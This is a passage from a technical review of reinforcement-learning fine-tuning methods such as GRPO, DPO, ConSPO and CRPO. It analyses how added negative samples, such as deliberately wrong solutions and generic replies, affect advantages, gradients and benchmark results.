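Here $m$ is the margin, the quantity inside the sigmoid of DPO's loss. It measures how far training has separated the two responses, relative to the reference model. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO's gradient is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.12 when it is 2 and 0.007 when it is 5. GRPO's factor $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ depends on the fraction of responses that were correct, not on how far training has separated the correct responses from the incorrect ones.

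Some later work overlooks this difference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives DPO's log-sigmoid loss as the approximate loss of two-response GRPO, with the old policy as the reference. At the first step on a batch, the two losses have gradients in the same direction because the margin is zero. But the old policy changes with every batch, which resets the margin in that formula to zero, while DPO's reference stays frozen, so its margin can build up throughout training. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, state that DPO shares GRPO's pairwise direction, and use this to justify DPO as a substitute that needs less compute. The directions match for a single pair, but an update over several pairs is a weighted sum, and different weights can change its direction.

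Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives a counterexample to full equivalence. Gaikwad's procedure reduces training objectives to a standard form and finds that ten of 33 methods, DPO included, have the same one. In all ten, the weight of a pair can depend on the prompt but not on which other responses are present. GRPO breaks this rule:

| Reward | GRPO advantage, group of two | GRPO advantage, group of four |
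|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.00 | +1.31 |
| 0.6 | −1.00 | +0.40 |
| 0.3 | | −0.29 |
| −0.2 | | −1.43 |

(Gaikwad rounds the standard deviation up to 0.45 and gets +0.39 for the second response.)

Adding two poor responses turns the second advantage from negative to positive, just as an added negative does. It also shrinks the gap between the first two advantages from 2.0 to 0.91, although neither response has changed. No method equivalent to DPO can do this. The change of sign alone would not rule out DPO, because DPO trained on all six pairs from the group of four would also start by raising the second response overall, which wins two of its three comparisons.

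The gap is the difference in rewards divided by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO omits this division, so its gap is 0.4 in both groups. The counterexample is therefore an objection to dividing by $\sigma$, and the lower baseline does not contribute to it. Gaikwad also classifies RLOO as group-dependent, but its gap varies only with group size.

The same dependence appears with right-or-wrong rewards. Mroueh solves for the policy that maximizes GRPO's objective with the KL penalty and without clipping. Compared with the reference model, that policy raises the log-odds of any correct response over any wrong one by

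$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the old policy's solve rate. DPO's derivation starts from a similar optimum, but there the shift is the difference in rewards divided by $\beta$, or $1/\beta$ in this case. GRPO's target is $2/\beta$ at a solve rate of 50% and $4.6/\beta$ at 95%, so it moves as the policy improves.

GRPO and DPO therefore have gradients of the same form, which raise the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. Their objectives differ, so a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

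### When the negative comes from another prompt

The algebra for right-or-wrong rewards holds no matter who wrote the wrong responses. Adding one failure to the saturated group of four gives a gradient of 0.4 times the difference between the average score of the correct responses and the score of the added one. Full use is therefore contrastive by Wu and colleagues' definition. In statistics-only use, the added response has a weight of zero, so a saturated group has no response to push down and the update is hardly contrastive, even by a generous definition.

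For graded rewards, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives a more general form of GRPO's objective. It is half the mean absolute advantage, multiplied by the difference between two weighted average scores, one for responses with rewards above the mean and one for those below. Each response is weighted by the absolute value of its advantage.

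In this form, ordinary GRPO contrasts the three better attempts in the tight group of six cooks with the three worse ones. When the generic assistant response is added as a negative, GRPO contrasts all six attempts with that response instead. In the spread-out group, the generic response carries 66% of the weight on the negative side, and the two worst attempts share the rest.

The control-variate argument does not transfer well to the generic response. Wu and colleagues expect correlation because the samples share a model and a prompt, and they say that GRPO may be ineffective when samples are independent and random, as in training from scratch. The generic response shares the model but not the prompt, which weakens the premise further. If its gradient is uncorrelated with those of the cooks, subtracting it adds noise.

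The subtraction also changes the training objective. Lowering the probability of the policy's own failures raises the solve rate on average, because the mean gradient of their log-probability is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Using a generic response instead introduces the cross-entropy term of full use, which has no fixed relation to the solve rate. The arcsine result also fails, because its proof requires gradients that average to zero over the policy's own samples.

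The word "contrastive" is more informative for added negatives than for ordinary GRPO. When all the samples come from the policy itself, it is just another description of a policy gradient. When added negatives are fully used, it describes an additional aim, which is to make the policy unlike a particular distribution. The two-response experiment is not evidence that this aim helps, because it paired a policy's own successes with its own failures.

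### A push that fades

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* also proposes a method, ConSPO, that gives group training a weight more like DPO's. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token, $s(y)=\frac1{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. It then applies a version of InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss that treats each positive as the right choice in a line-up with all the negatives. For correct response $i$, the probability of the right choice is

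$$P_i=\frac{\exp(s_i^+/\tau)}{\exp(s_i^+/\tau)+\sum_j\exp(s_j^-/\tau)}$$

and training maximizes the average of $\tau\log P_i$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score.

The upward push on the score of correct response $i$ is proportional to $1-P_i$, so it shrinks as that score rises relative to those of the wrong responses. The wrong responses together get an equal downward push, with more of it going to the more probable ones. With one correct and one wrong response, $1-P_i$ is a sigmoid of the gap between their scores, as in DPO. ConSPO also subtracts a small margin, which grows from 0 to 0.01 early in training, from the correct responses' scores so that the push lasts a little longer.

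The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for the Llama 3.2 model, at each method's best checkpoint.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | not given | 60.2 | 63.0 |
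| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.4 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.9 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

ConSPO did better than GRPO on all six models. On the smallest DeepSeek model, replacing InfoNCE with GRPO's plain difference of averages lowered the score from 44.4 to 42.7. Removing the margin instead lowered it to 44.1. That 0.3-point drop is probably noise, because a margin of 0.01 at the temperature used, $\tau=10$, changes the weights by less than one part in a thousand. The drop gives a rough idea of how much two nearly identical runs can differ.

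The fading itself may not explain the gains. In a group with four correct and four wrong responses, $1-P_i$ is 0.80 when all scores are equal. If tokens in the correct responses are on average 1.65 times as probable as tokens in the wrong ones, it falls only to 0.79. ConSPO has a much larger effect on the balance between prompts. With equal scores, the total push is 0.88 for a group with one success in eight and 0.50 for a group with seven, whereas GRPO gives both groups 0.33. The extra weight on hard prompts could account for part of the improvement.

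At these settings the loss would also do little to stop the push against a generic response. TOPR's weight uses the probability of the whole response, so it can shrink to almost nothing for a long generic one, but ConSPO averages over tokens. If a generic response's tokens are on average 10% less probable than those of an in-character one, its weight in a group of just these two responses falls only from 0.500 to 0.497. A lower temperature would make the push fade sooner, but the parameter study links very low temperatures to less stable training, possibly because the update concentrates on a few high-scoring negatives.

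## Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

Adding a negative sample could help by lowering the baseline, by giving training a text to make less likely, or both. Yang and colleagues come closest to separating these effects. They trained the same models on the same problems using either zero-padding, which only lowers the baseline, or wrong answers that the policy wrote on request.

### Zero-padding and real wrong answers

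The training data are about 4,300 problems from the MATH dataset that the untrained model solved in all eight attempts. Ordinary GRPO samples eight responses to each problem. In the version with added negatives, two of the eight come from a prompt that also tells the model to solve the problem as a student with one subtle and plausible misconception, follow it consistently, never mention it, and end with an incorrect answer. These negatives have the right style but the wrong content, unlike CRPO's generic response, which is a reasonable reply in the wrong style.

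Each correct response then gets an advantage of +0.54 and each wrong one −1.62. Zero-padding keeps all eight correct responses and gives each of them +0.47 with two zeros, or +0.58 with three. A correct response therefore gets about the same upward push either way, but only the real wrong answers give training something to push down. (These figures use $n-1$ in the standard deviation, as Yang and colleagues do in their derivation.)

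The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks. Four test mathematics, two test general reasoning and science, and two test how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| Zero-padding, two zeros | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| Zero-padding, three zeros | 30.70 | 35.87 |
| Added wrong answers | 31.53 | 41.22 |

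Adding wrong answers gave the best scores on both models. Zero-padding helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one. On the larger model, Yang and colleagues also tried padding with one zero (36.60), eight zeros (32.36) and a random number (34.51). All five padded runs scored below GRPO, and three scored below the untrained model.

On the four mathematics benchmarks, the padded runs averaged 5.6 to 12.3 points below GRPO, but on the other four they stayed within 1.4 points of its average. With eight zeros, the model solved 3.7% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 27.4% after GRPO and 13.1% before training.

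GRPO's own gain could have come from groups that contained real failures, since saturated groups give it nothing to learn from. A problem that the model solves 95% of the time still has a two-in-three chance of passing the eight-out-of-eight filter, so training would have included some groups with failures. Zero-padding adds an upward push in the saturated groups. Since a lower baseline alone doesn't change the direction of the average update, this push mostly adds drift, which could drown out the few useful updates.

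Most of these results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues report repeats only for the smaller model, with three runs of GRPO, which averaged 29.38, and three with added wrong answers, which averaged 32.04. The worst run with wrong answers (31.54) beat the best GRPO run (29.74), so that gain is unlikely to be luck. The padding results are less certain, because going from two zeros to three changes each advantage by only 0.11, yet the larger model's score changed by three points.

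Other ways of restoring a signal had mixed results. Sampling at a higher temperature gave 29.74 on the smaller model and 38.05 on the larger one. Adding a learned reward model's score, which can distinguish between correct responses, gave 29.62 and 40.24. On the larger model, this finer reward for the policy's own responses produced about 60% of the gain from adding wrong answers.

### How to write a wrong answer

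Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of producing the two wrong answers. The first changes only the final answer of a correct solution. The second gives the model the start of a solution and has it continue towards a specified wrong answer. The third is the standard method, in which the model writes the whole wrong solution itself.

All three put six rewards of 1 and two of 0 in the group, so the baseline and the advantages are identical. Any difference in the results must come from the text or from chance. Comparing the three therefore tests the text's role more cleanly than the comparison with zero-padding does.

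| Wrong answers | 1.7B: all | 1.7B: maths | 1.7B: other | 4B: all | 4B: maths | 4B: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 28.93 | 26.5 | 31.3 | 38.74 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| Final answer changed | 27.70 | 20.9 | 34.5 | 33.38 | 24.2 | 42.6 |
| Continued to a given wrong answer | 30.29 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 37.31 | 33.7 | 41.0 |
| Whole solution wrong | 31.53 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 41.22 | 38.8 | 43.6 |

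Changing only the final answer was worse than adding no negatives at all. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between sound reasoning and a low reward, and the group's arithmetic supports them. The same policy produced the reasoning in the altered solutions and in the six correct ones, so the positive and negative updates to that reasoning cancel on average (6 × 0.54 = 2 × 1.62). This leaves sampling noise and a push against a final answer that the model would almost never give after that reasoning. As with zero-padding, the model learns nothing from the group about how to reason better.

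On the larger model, wrong solutions brought no gain in mathematics over GRPO. The whole improvement came from the other benchmarks, chiefly GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, and the two instruction-following tests. GRPO had lowered the GPQA-Diamond score from 38.9 to 31.3, so most of the rise to 40.4 with wrong solutions was a recovery. The lack of a gain in mathematics complicates Yang and colleagues' explanation that the successes come from negatives that reveal plausible reasoning failures, since such negatives should help most in mathematics.

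Scores outside mathematics improved with all three kinds of negative sample, including the kind where only the final answer was wrong, so a well-written wrong solution mattered mainly for mathematics. The results don't explain why lowering the probability of mathematics solutions should make a model better at following instructions.

The pattern was different for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall average was 24.97 with GRPO and 25.63 with added wrong answers. The mathematics average rose from 15.8 to 18.7, but the average of the other four scores fell from 34.1 to 32.6. Five of the eight scores fell. Each method was run only once, so these results are weak evidence that the benefit carries over to other model families.

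### Mixed and growing data

Real training sets also contain problems that the model sometimes fails, so Yang and colleagues varied the share of saturated problems and added wrong answers only to saturated groups. The average score was 1.81 to 3.09 points higher than GRPO's at every share they tested. With 40% saturated problems, it was 39.78, compared with 37.97 for GRPO.

The largest reported gain on a single benchmark is less convincing. With 80% saturated problems, the AIME 2025 score was 15.2% for GRPO and 30.2% with wrong answers. This difference alone adds 1.9 points to an eight-benchmark average. But the larger model had reached 27.4% with GRPO on entirely saturated data. If this is the same model, as the averages suggest, much of the gap may be due to an unusually poor GRPO run.

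In another experiment, the method checked every ten steps for problems that the policy had newly mastered and began adding wrong answers to them. It found 443 such problems by step 80, while the AIME 2025 score rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. Yang and colleagues call this result preliminary. They give no GRPO run for comparison, so the experiment shows that training can continue this way, but not how much the recycled problems contributed.

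### What the padding comparison leaves open

The wrong answers replace two correct responses, while zero-padding keeps all eight, so the two methods differ in how many correct solutions they reinforce as well as in whether they make any response less likely. A cleaner control would use the same six correct and two wrong responses but give the wrong ones no gradient. Every correct response would keep its advantage of +0.54, and the only change would be that training no longer directly lowers the probability of the wrong text.

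The wrong answers also come from a different prompt, which makes them off-policy. The experiments don't compare them with mistakes the policy makes under the ordinary prompt. Such mistakes are rare on these problems, but enough sampling would produce some.

The importance ratios are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues don't specify which prompt they use to compute the old probabilities of the wrong answers. Their formula treats every response as a sample from the old policy. If the code keeps the probabilities from generation, clipping would tend to remove the push against the words that contain the mistake, as it did for "Certainly" in the ship's cook example.

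Finally, training lasted only about 67 batches (two passes over 4,300 problems in batches of 128). The push against an off-policy response doesn't stop on its own, and such a short run can't show whether it eventually does harm. The KL penalty would offer little protection because its coefficient was 0.001. Even if the code applies the penalty to the wrong answers, it would balance the push only once a token's probability had fallen to about 1/1,600 of its value under the reference model.

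### Near misses and nonsense

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, tested different kinds of wrong answers directly, although their method has no group baseline. It trains the policy to give each stored response a fixed target probability:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\to\;\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over 24 responses from the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the reference model solves a problem every time, $Z$ is $e^5\approx148$, so the target for a response with reward 0 is 1/148 of its reference probability. Training lowers the response's probability until it reaches that target and raises it if it falls further, whereas GRPO has no such stopping point for negatives.

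Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 16,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, the data included two correct solutions from a stronger model and 40 responses from the model in training. They varied the wrong solutions from the stronger model. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Wrong solutions per problem | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
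|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | 66.69% |
| One | 44.56% | 68.72% |
| Two | 44.11% | 67.02% |
| One, without a readable final answer | 43.19% | 66.59% |
| One, with a readable but wrong final answer | 44.80% | 68.91% |
| One, with clearly invalid reasoning | 42.64% | 62.66% |
| One, nearly correct | 45.18% | 70.61% |

One wrong solution helped, but a second reduced the gain. In a related test with three solutions per problem from the stronger model, accuracy was 43.46% when all three were correct, 44.56% with one wrong, 43.19% with two wrong and 42.50% with all three wrong. The kind of wrong solution mattered more than the number. Nearly correct solutions helped most, and incoherent ones made results worse.

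Each of these comparisons uses a single run, and the effects are surprisingly large for one response among more than 40. The repeated runs elsewhere in the work don't give a useful estimate of the noise. The reported standard deviation across five runs of the full method on AIME 2025 is 0.06 points, or about half an answer out of 960, whereas independent training runs would normally differ by much more.

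The nearly correct group includes solutions whose only error is in the final answer, which resemble the negatives that did worst for Yang and colleagues. Deng and colleagues also found that almost-right failures can hold back correct responses. The update rule may explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues' method stops at a target while GRPO applies the same negative advantage every time. The source of the negatives may also matter, since a stronger model's real mistake differs from a copy of the policy's own correct solution with a new answer attached. Neither experiment separates these explanations, so it isn't yet safe to recommend near misses for GRPO.

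### Negatives from a weaker model

*On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2026) took its negative samples from a weaker model. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and a stronger teacher scores every token. The score is the token's log probability under the teacher minus its log probability under the student. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

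Hwang and colleagues replaced some or all of the student's responses with responses from a smaller model $\pi_n$ of the same family. Given the text so far, the average score of its next token is

$$\mathbb E_{y_t\sim\pi_n}\big[\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\|\pi_\theta)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n\|\pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

The average score is negative when the weaker model is closer to the student than to the teacher. Training then lowers, on average, the probability of what the weaker model writes. But it still raises the probability of any token that the teacher rates as more likely than the student does, whereas GRPO gives every token in a wrong answer the same advantage. The scores go to zero as the student comes to match the teacher.

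The method worked best when the models answered without long reasoning first. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.3 to 56.3 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 62.2 to 70.5 for a four-billion-parameter one. With long reasoning, the gains were under two points. In tests with the smaller student, only responses from a model weaker than the student worked better than the student's own. Responses from stronger models, including the teacher, made the results worse.

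One further test is closer to Yang and colleagues' approach, because it makes the student itself produce worse responses. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Source of the responses | Average |
|---|---|
| The student as usual | 42.9 |
| The student at a higher temperature | 43.8 |
| The student, told to answer at elementary-school level | 43.9 |
| The student with three layers removed | 42.1 |
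| A separate, weaker model | 46.3 |

Changing the prompt improved the score by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.4 for using the weaker model. A model prompted to act like a poor student may not make the same mistakes as a real one. The result applies only loosely to GRPO, where no teacher corrects individual tokens, but it is a reason to doubt that a changed prompt is the best source of negatives.

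### One wrong answer may not represent the others

Correct solutions to a problem tend to resemble each other more than wrong ones do, because there are many ways to be wrong. Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *RLCSD*, where they used wrong solutions as hints instead of as members of the group. Their method computes the probability of each token in a response twice, once with a correct solution in the prompt and once with a wrong solution that the prompt also presents as correct. The first log-probability minus the second indicates how strongly the token is associated with right or wrong reasoning. This difference should be positive on average for a correct response and negative for an incorrect one.

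For correct responses, the sign was right 98.9% of the time. For incorrect responses, a single wrong hint could do no better than chance. The sign was wrong in 51% of cases when a language model picked the hint least similar to the response. Averaging the probabilities over several randomly chosen wrong hints reduced this to under 8%. The 51% figure is a deliberate worst case, so part of the improvement comes from no longer choosing the least suitable hint.

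The effect on training is a fairer measure. When Qwen3-4B was trained with one wrong hint instead of four, its average score fell from 78.4 to 76.8 in mathematics and from 68.2 to 64.4 on logic puzzles.

These hints only adjust the size of GRPO's updates within a response, so the error rates don't carry over to added negatives. The variety of mistakes does matter for added negatives, because making a solution that confuses area with perimeter less likely does little to prevent an arithmetic slip. Yang and colleagues prompt for a new misconception each time, which should discourage more kinds of error than reusing one stored answer would.

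### A correct answer among failures

*Group Contrastive Policy Optimization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite case, in which every response is wrong. Its method, GCPO, replaces one of 16 wrong responses with a correct solution from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. This raises the group's mean reward from 0 to 1/16, giving the correct solution an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$ and each remaining wrong response an advantage of about −0.26.

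The added solution is off-policy, like Yang and colleagues' wrong answers, but raising a response's probability is safer than lowering it, because the update shrinks as the probability approaches one. GCPO computes the importance ratio using the old policy's probabilities for the added solution under the training prompt, and uses the ratio only to limit the size of each update. Wu and colleagues state that this doesn't correct for the solution's outside source.

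A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 47.6% on ten mathematical reasoning benchmarks after training with GCPO, compared with 44.7% after DAPO. For a model with eight billion parameters, the figures were 67.0% and 66.3%. Both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before these experiments. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the added solutions easier to learn from than solutions from an unrelated model.

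Two variations on the smaller model show what the method depends on. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Before training | 21.1% |
| GCPO | 27.2% |
| Correct solution added to every group | 19.6% |
| Negative advantage for every response, including the correct solution | 22.9% |

Giving every response the same negative advantage removed most of the gain, so non-zero advantages alone aren't enough. The policy also has to move towards the added solution. Yang and colleagues found much the same with zero-padding on their larger model.

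Adding the solution to every group left the model worse than before training. Groups that already contain a success don't need the added solution, and it weakens the training signal from their own successes. For example, a lone success among 16 responses normally gets an advantage of 3.87. Replacing one of the failures with a correct solution lowers that to 2.65, and the added solution gets the same advantage.

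## Generic answers as negatives in character training

Tang and colleagues presented CRPO at ICML in 2026. It adds a generic reply to the group instead of wrong answers like those Yang and colleagues tested.

The case for adding a generic reply starts from a weakness of group comparisons. Suppose training has already made all six cook replies sound much like the polite assistant. They give sound advice about dinner, and one or two still grumble a little. GRPO compares them only with each other, so about half get positive advantages although all six have mostly lost the character. Tang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model generic expressions. Adding a generic reply to the group gives the others a reply to outscore, and if it receives a gradient, training also pushes the model away from the style it was drifting towards.

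Each group of seven replies has six ordinary ones and one generic one. The model writes the generic reply without the character settings, but it still sees the dialogue so far, and conversations in the training data run to about 11 turns. The reply may therefore be less generic than its name suggests. In one test case, a street vendor called Xiaoming has told the user that she has no holidays, and the user then asks why she has no time if her work is so flexible. The model could get this right without her profile, because the answer is in the dialogue. In another, a villainous talking cake has been threatening people for the whole conversation, and a capable model would probably continue in the same voice without the profile.

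### What the rewards measure

The rewards come from earlier work by the same group. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Character-R1*, have the model reason before it replies and state what the reply should focus on. It chooses from ten labels, such as memory, style and emotion, and adds a short description. Three rewards follow:

| Reward | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Whether the label exactly matches the annotated one | 0.4 |
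| Focus description | Word overlap with the annotated description | 0.2 |
| Reference | Word overlap between the reply and a reference reply | 0.2 |

A program can check all three, which makes them harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But the labels correspond to the dimensions of CharacterBench, the benchmark that supplies both the training data and the main test. The focus reward therefore trains the model partly to recognize what a CharacterBench question tests.

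The reference reward is also a rough measure of character. In the Xiaoming case, Tang and colleagues praise CRPO's reply, in which she says she has no holidays and has to work every day. They criticize a rival method's reply, "Yes, my business is flexible, but I have to work a lot," for accepting the user's false premise. Yet the criticized reply has more word overlap with the reference. Six of its 12 words match, compared with 3 of 14 in the praised reply, if each reference word can match only once.

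CRPO divides its reward into a task part and a style part and calculates an advantage for each. The total is

$$A_i=0.55\,A_i^{\text{task}}+0.45\,A_i^{\text{style}}$$

The method's description doesn't specify which rewards apply to which of the two parts. The focus rewards fit the task part best, and the reference reward, which Tang and colleagues describe as a guide to style, fits the other part.

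Separate advantages for the task and style rewards make sense when one reward varies much more than the other. If the two were added directly, the more variable one would dominate the ranking of the group. Dividing each by its own standard deviation first lets the style reward affect the ranking even when task rewards vary widely.

### The second normalization cancels the first

The task advantage is ordinary GRPO. For style, CRPO first compares each reward with the running mean $\bar\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\bar\sigma_c$ of past rewards for character $c$:

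$$z_i=\frac{R_i^{\text{style}}-\bar\mu_c}{\bar\sigma_c}$$

This step deals with the drift directly. If all six cooks score far below the character's usual level, all six get negative advantages, with no need for a generic reply. (The running mean follows the policy, though, so a slow enough drift would pull the standard down with it.)

When CRPO adds the generic reply, it also normalizes the style values within the group, after the first step. The running statistics are the same for every reply to the same prompt, so they drop out:

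$$\frac{z_i-\operatorname{mean}(z)}{\operatorname{std}(z)}=\frac{\big(R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)\big)/\bar\sigma_c}{\operatorname{std}(R)/\bar\sigma_c}=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

The result equals GRPO's advantage for the raw style rewards, apart from the tiny constants that prevent division by zero. The table shows both steps for six cooks who have drifted, with a running mean of 0.65 and a running standard deviation of 0.15.

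| Style reward | After the first step | After both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.33 | +1.17 |
| 0.28 | −2.47 | +0.84 |
| 0.26 | −2.60 | +0.51 |
| 0.24 | −2.73 | +0.19 |
| 0.22 | −2.87 | −0.14 |
| 0.20 | −3.00 | −0.47 |
| 0.10 (generic) | −3.67 | −2.10 |

After the first step, training would discourage every reply. After both steps, it encourages four of the six replies in which the cook has drifted, while GRPO without the generic reply would encourage only three. So in the situation that motivates CRPO, the lower baseline makes training encourage one more reply that has lost the character. Any protection against drift has to come from discouraging the generic reply itself.

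Using only one of the steps doesn't give both intended effects either. The first step alone compares each reply with the character's history, so the generic reply wouldn't change the other six style advantages, and the second step alone doesn't use the history. If the second step subtracts the group mean without dividing again, the running mean still cancels, but the running standard deviation still scales the advantages.

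In the training curves, style rewards rose further under CRPO than under GDPO, which also normalizes rewards separately. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to CRPO's comparison with each character's own history. But if the code follows the method as written, that history doesn't affect the style advantages, and CRPO's two streams are close to GDPO's with a generic reply added.

Character-R1 has a milder version of the problem. It normalizes each of its three rewards by running statistics, adds them up, and passes the sum to GRPO. The running means cancel in GRPO too, but the three standard deviations don't, because they change the relative weights of the rewards.

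### A generic reply can be good at the task

The generic reply is supposed to score badly on style, but it may do well on the task, particularly when the answer is in the dialogue. It then raises the group's mean task score, which makes the in-character replies score lower relative to that mean.

If its task advantage is +1.0 and its style advantage is −1.0, the total is

$$0.55\times1.0+0.45\times(-1.0)=+0.10$$

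and training makes the generic reply more likely. The seven totals add up to zero, so the six ordinary replies share a total of −0.10. The negative has become a positive example.

How often this happens depends on how much the generic reply stands out. In the spread-out group of cooks, its style advantage was −1.89, so its task advantage would have to exceed 1.55 for the total to be positive. With right-or-wrong task rewards, it would have to be the only correct reply of the seven (a task advantage of 2.45) or one of two (1.58). Such groups should be uncommon unless the character's description interferes with the task. A style advantage of only −1.0 is easier to outweigh, and is more likely when the model picks up the character's voice from the dialogue.

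More often, a competent generic reply would only reduce how much training lowers its own probability. CRPO could avoid both problems by calculating task advantages from the six ordinary replies alone and giving the generic reply only a style advantage.

The size of the problem also depends on which parts of the system prompt are removed. The training prompt contains the character's profile, instructions for the reasoning and focus labels, and a required answer format. One passage in *CRPO* describes removing the character settings, while in another, only the dialogue remains. If the focus instructions stay, the generic reply can earn full task rewards and raise the baseline. If they are also removed, the reply will probably earn no focus reward, whatever its style. It then becomes a low outlier on the task as well, which compresses the task differences among the other six replies, and the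 model can move away from it just by using the required format.

### Whether the generic reply gets a gradient

Tang and colleagues say that the generic reply lowers the baseline and so forces the model to differ as much as possible from generic features. A lower baseline alone can't do this, so their claim makes sense only under full use.

The formulas also suggest this. The objective sums over every member of the group, including the generic reply, and conditions all probabilities on the same prompt $x$. Taken literally, this means that both the numerator and the denominator of the importance ratio use the generic reply's probability under the character prompt. The push against the reply would then begin at full strength.

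The README for Tang and colleagues' released code doesn't settle either point. It lists a "crpo" advantage estimator in a copy of the EasyR1 training library but doesn't mention the generic reply. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check both points, because using the probabilities from generation would distort the push, as in the "Certainly" and "stew" example.

Another part of CRPO compares the two probabilities explicitly. For an ordinary reply $y$ and the generic reply $a$, it calculates

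$$p=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}$$

and multiplies the advantage of $y$ by $1-\gamma H(p)$, where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy. The aim is to learn less from replies that the model finds hard to tell apart from generic ones. The listed settings give an "entropy suppress" value of 0.02. If this is $\gamma$, the largest possible reduction is 1.4%, since $H$ never exceeds 0.69. The accompanying proof assumes that the multiplier can fall close to zero, which these settings rule out.

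Most reductions would be far smaller still, because whole replies usually differ in probability by large factors, and a difference of 10 in log-probability already lowers $H$ to 0.0005. The generic reply is compared with itself, which gives $p=0.5$, so its advantage always gets the largest reduction. With a bigger $\gamma$, this safeguard would mainly protect the reply that CRPO is meant to make less likely.

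CRPO also weakens the KL penalty for characters whose dialogue is less predictable, so the policy can move further from the reference model. Any benefit from this part of the method, which Tang and colleagues call adaptive exploitation, is therefore more likely to come from the KL adjustment than from the entropy weighting.

### Results on CharacterBench

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 650 random samples from CharacterBench. They list one random seed. They made 30 passes over the data and sampled replies to 512 prompts at a time, which makes fewer than 40 rounds of sampling.

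For *CharacterBench*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 22,859 replies by 3,956 characters and had people score them. They then trained a judge model on these scores so that new models could be tested without human raters. The benchmark covers 11 dimensions, two of them in two versions, and converts all scores to a five-point scale.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. "Behavior" is the average of the two tests of whether a reply follows the conduct and speaking style in the profile.

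| Training | Overall | Behavior | Human-likeness | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.701 | 3.756 | 3.445 | 3.270 |
| GRPO | 3.829 | 3.856 | 3.405 | 3.295 |
| CRPO | 4.043 | 4.093 | 3.300 | 3.130 |
| CRPO without the generic reply | 3.942 | 3.818 | 3.215 | 3.025 |
| CRPO without separate streams | 3.811 | 3.975 | 3.010 | 2.915 |
| CRPO without adaptive exploitation | 3.962 | 4.090 | 3.015 | 3.110 |

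Removing the generic reply lowered the overall score by 0.101, nearly half of CRPO's lead over GRPO. This is the most direct evidence that adding it helps. Each average includes 13 scores, so the choice of test questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but two single training runs could differ by this much by chance.

The comparison may also have changed two things at once, because *CRPO* introduces the second normalization of style rewards as part of adding the generic reply. If the version without that reply also lacks this normalization, its style advantages come from the running average instead, and the 0.101 is the combined effect of both changes.

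Tang and colleagues didn't test GRPO with only a generic reply added. The closest version they tested was CRPO without separate streams, which keeps both the generic reply and the adaptive part. It scored 3.811, slightly below plain GRPO. So there is no sign that adding a generic reply helps when task and style share one reward.

### Behavior and engagement

Tang and colleagues write that removing the generic reply caused the most significant drop in engagement. Their results don't support this. Engagement fell from 3.130 to 3.025 without the generic reply, but it fell further, to 2.915, without the separate streams. The claim is also wrong if it means that engagement fell more than the other scores, because removing the generic reply lowered the two behavior scores by 0.250 and 0.300 and engagement by 0.105.

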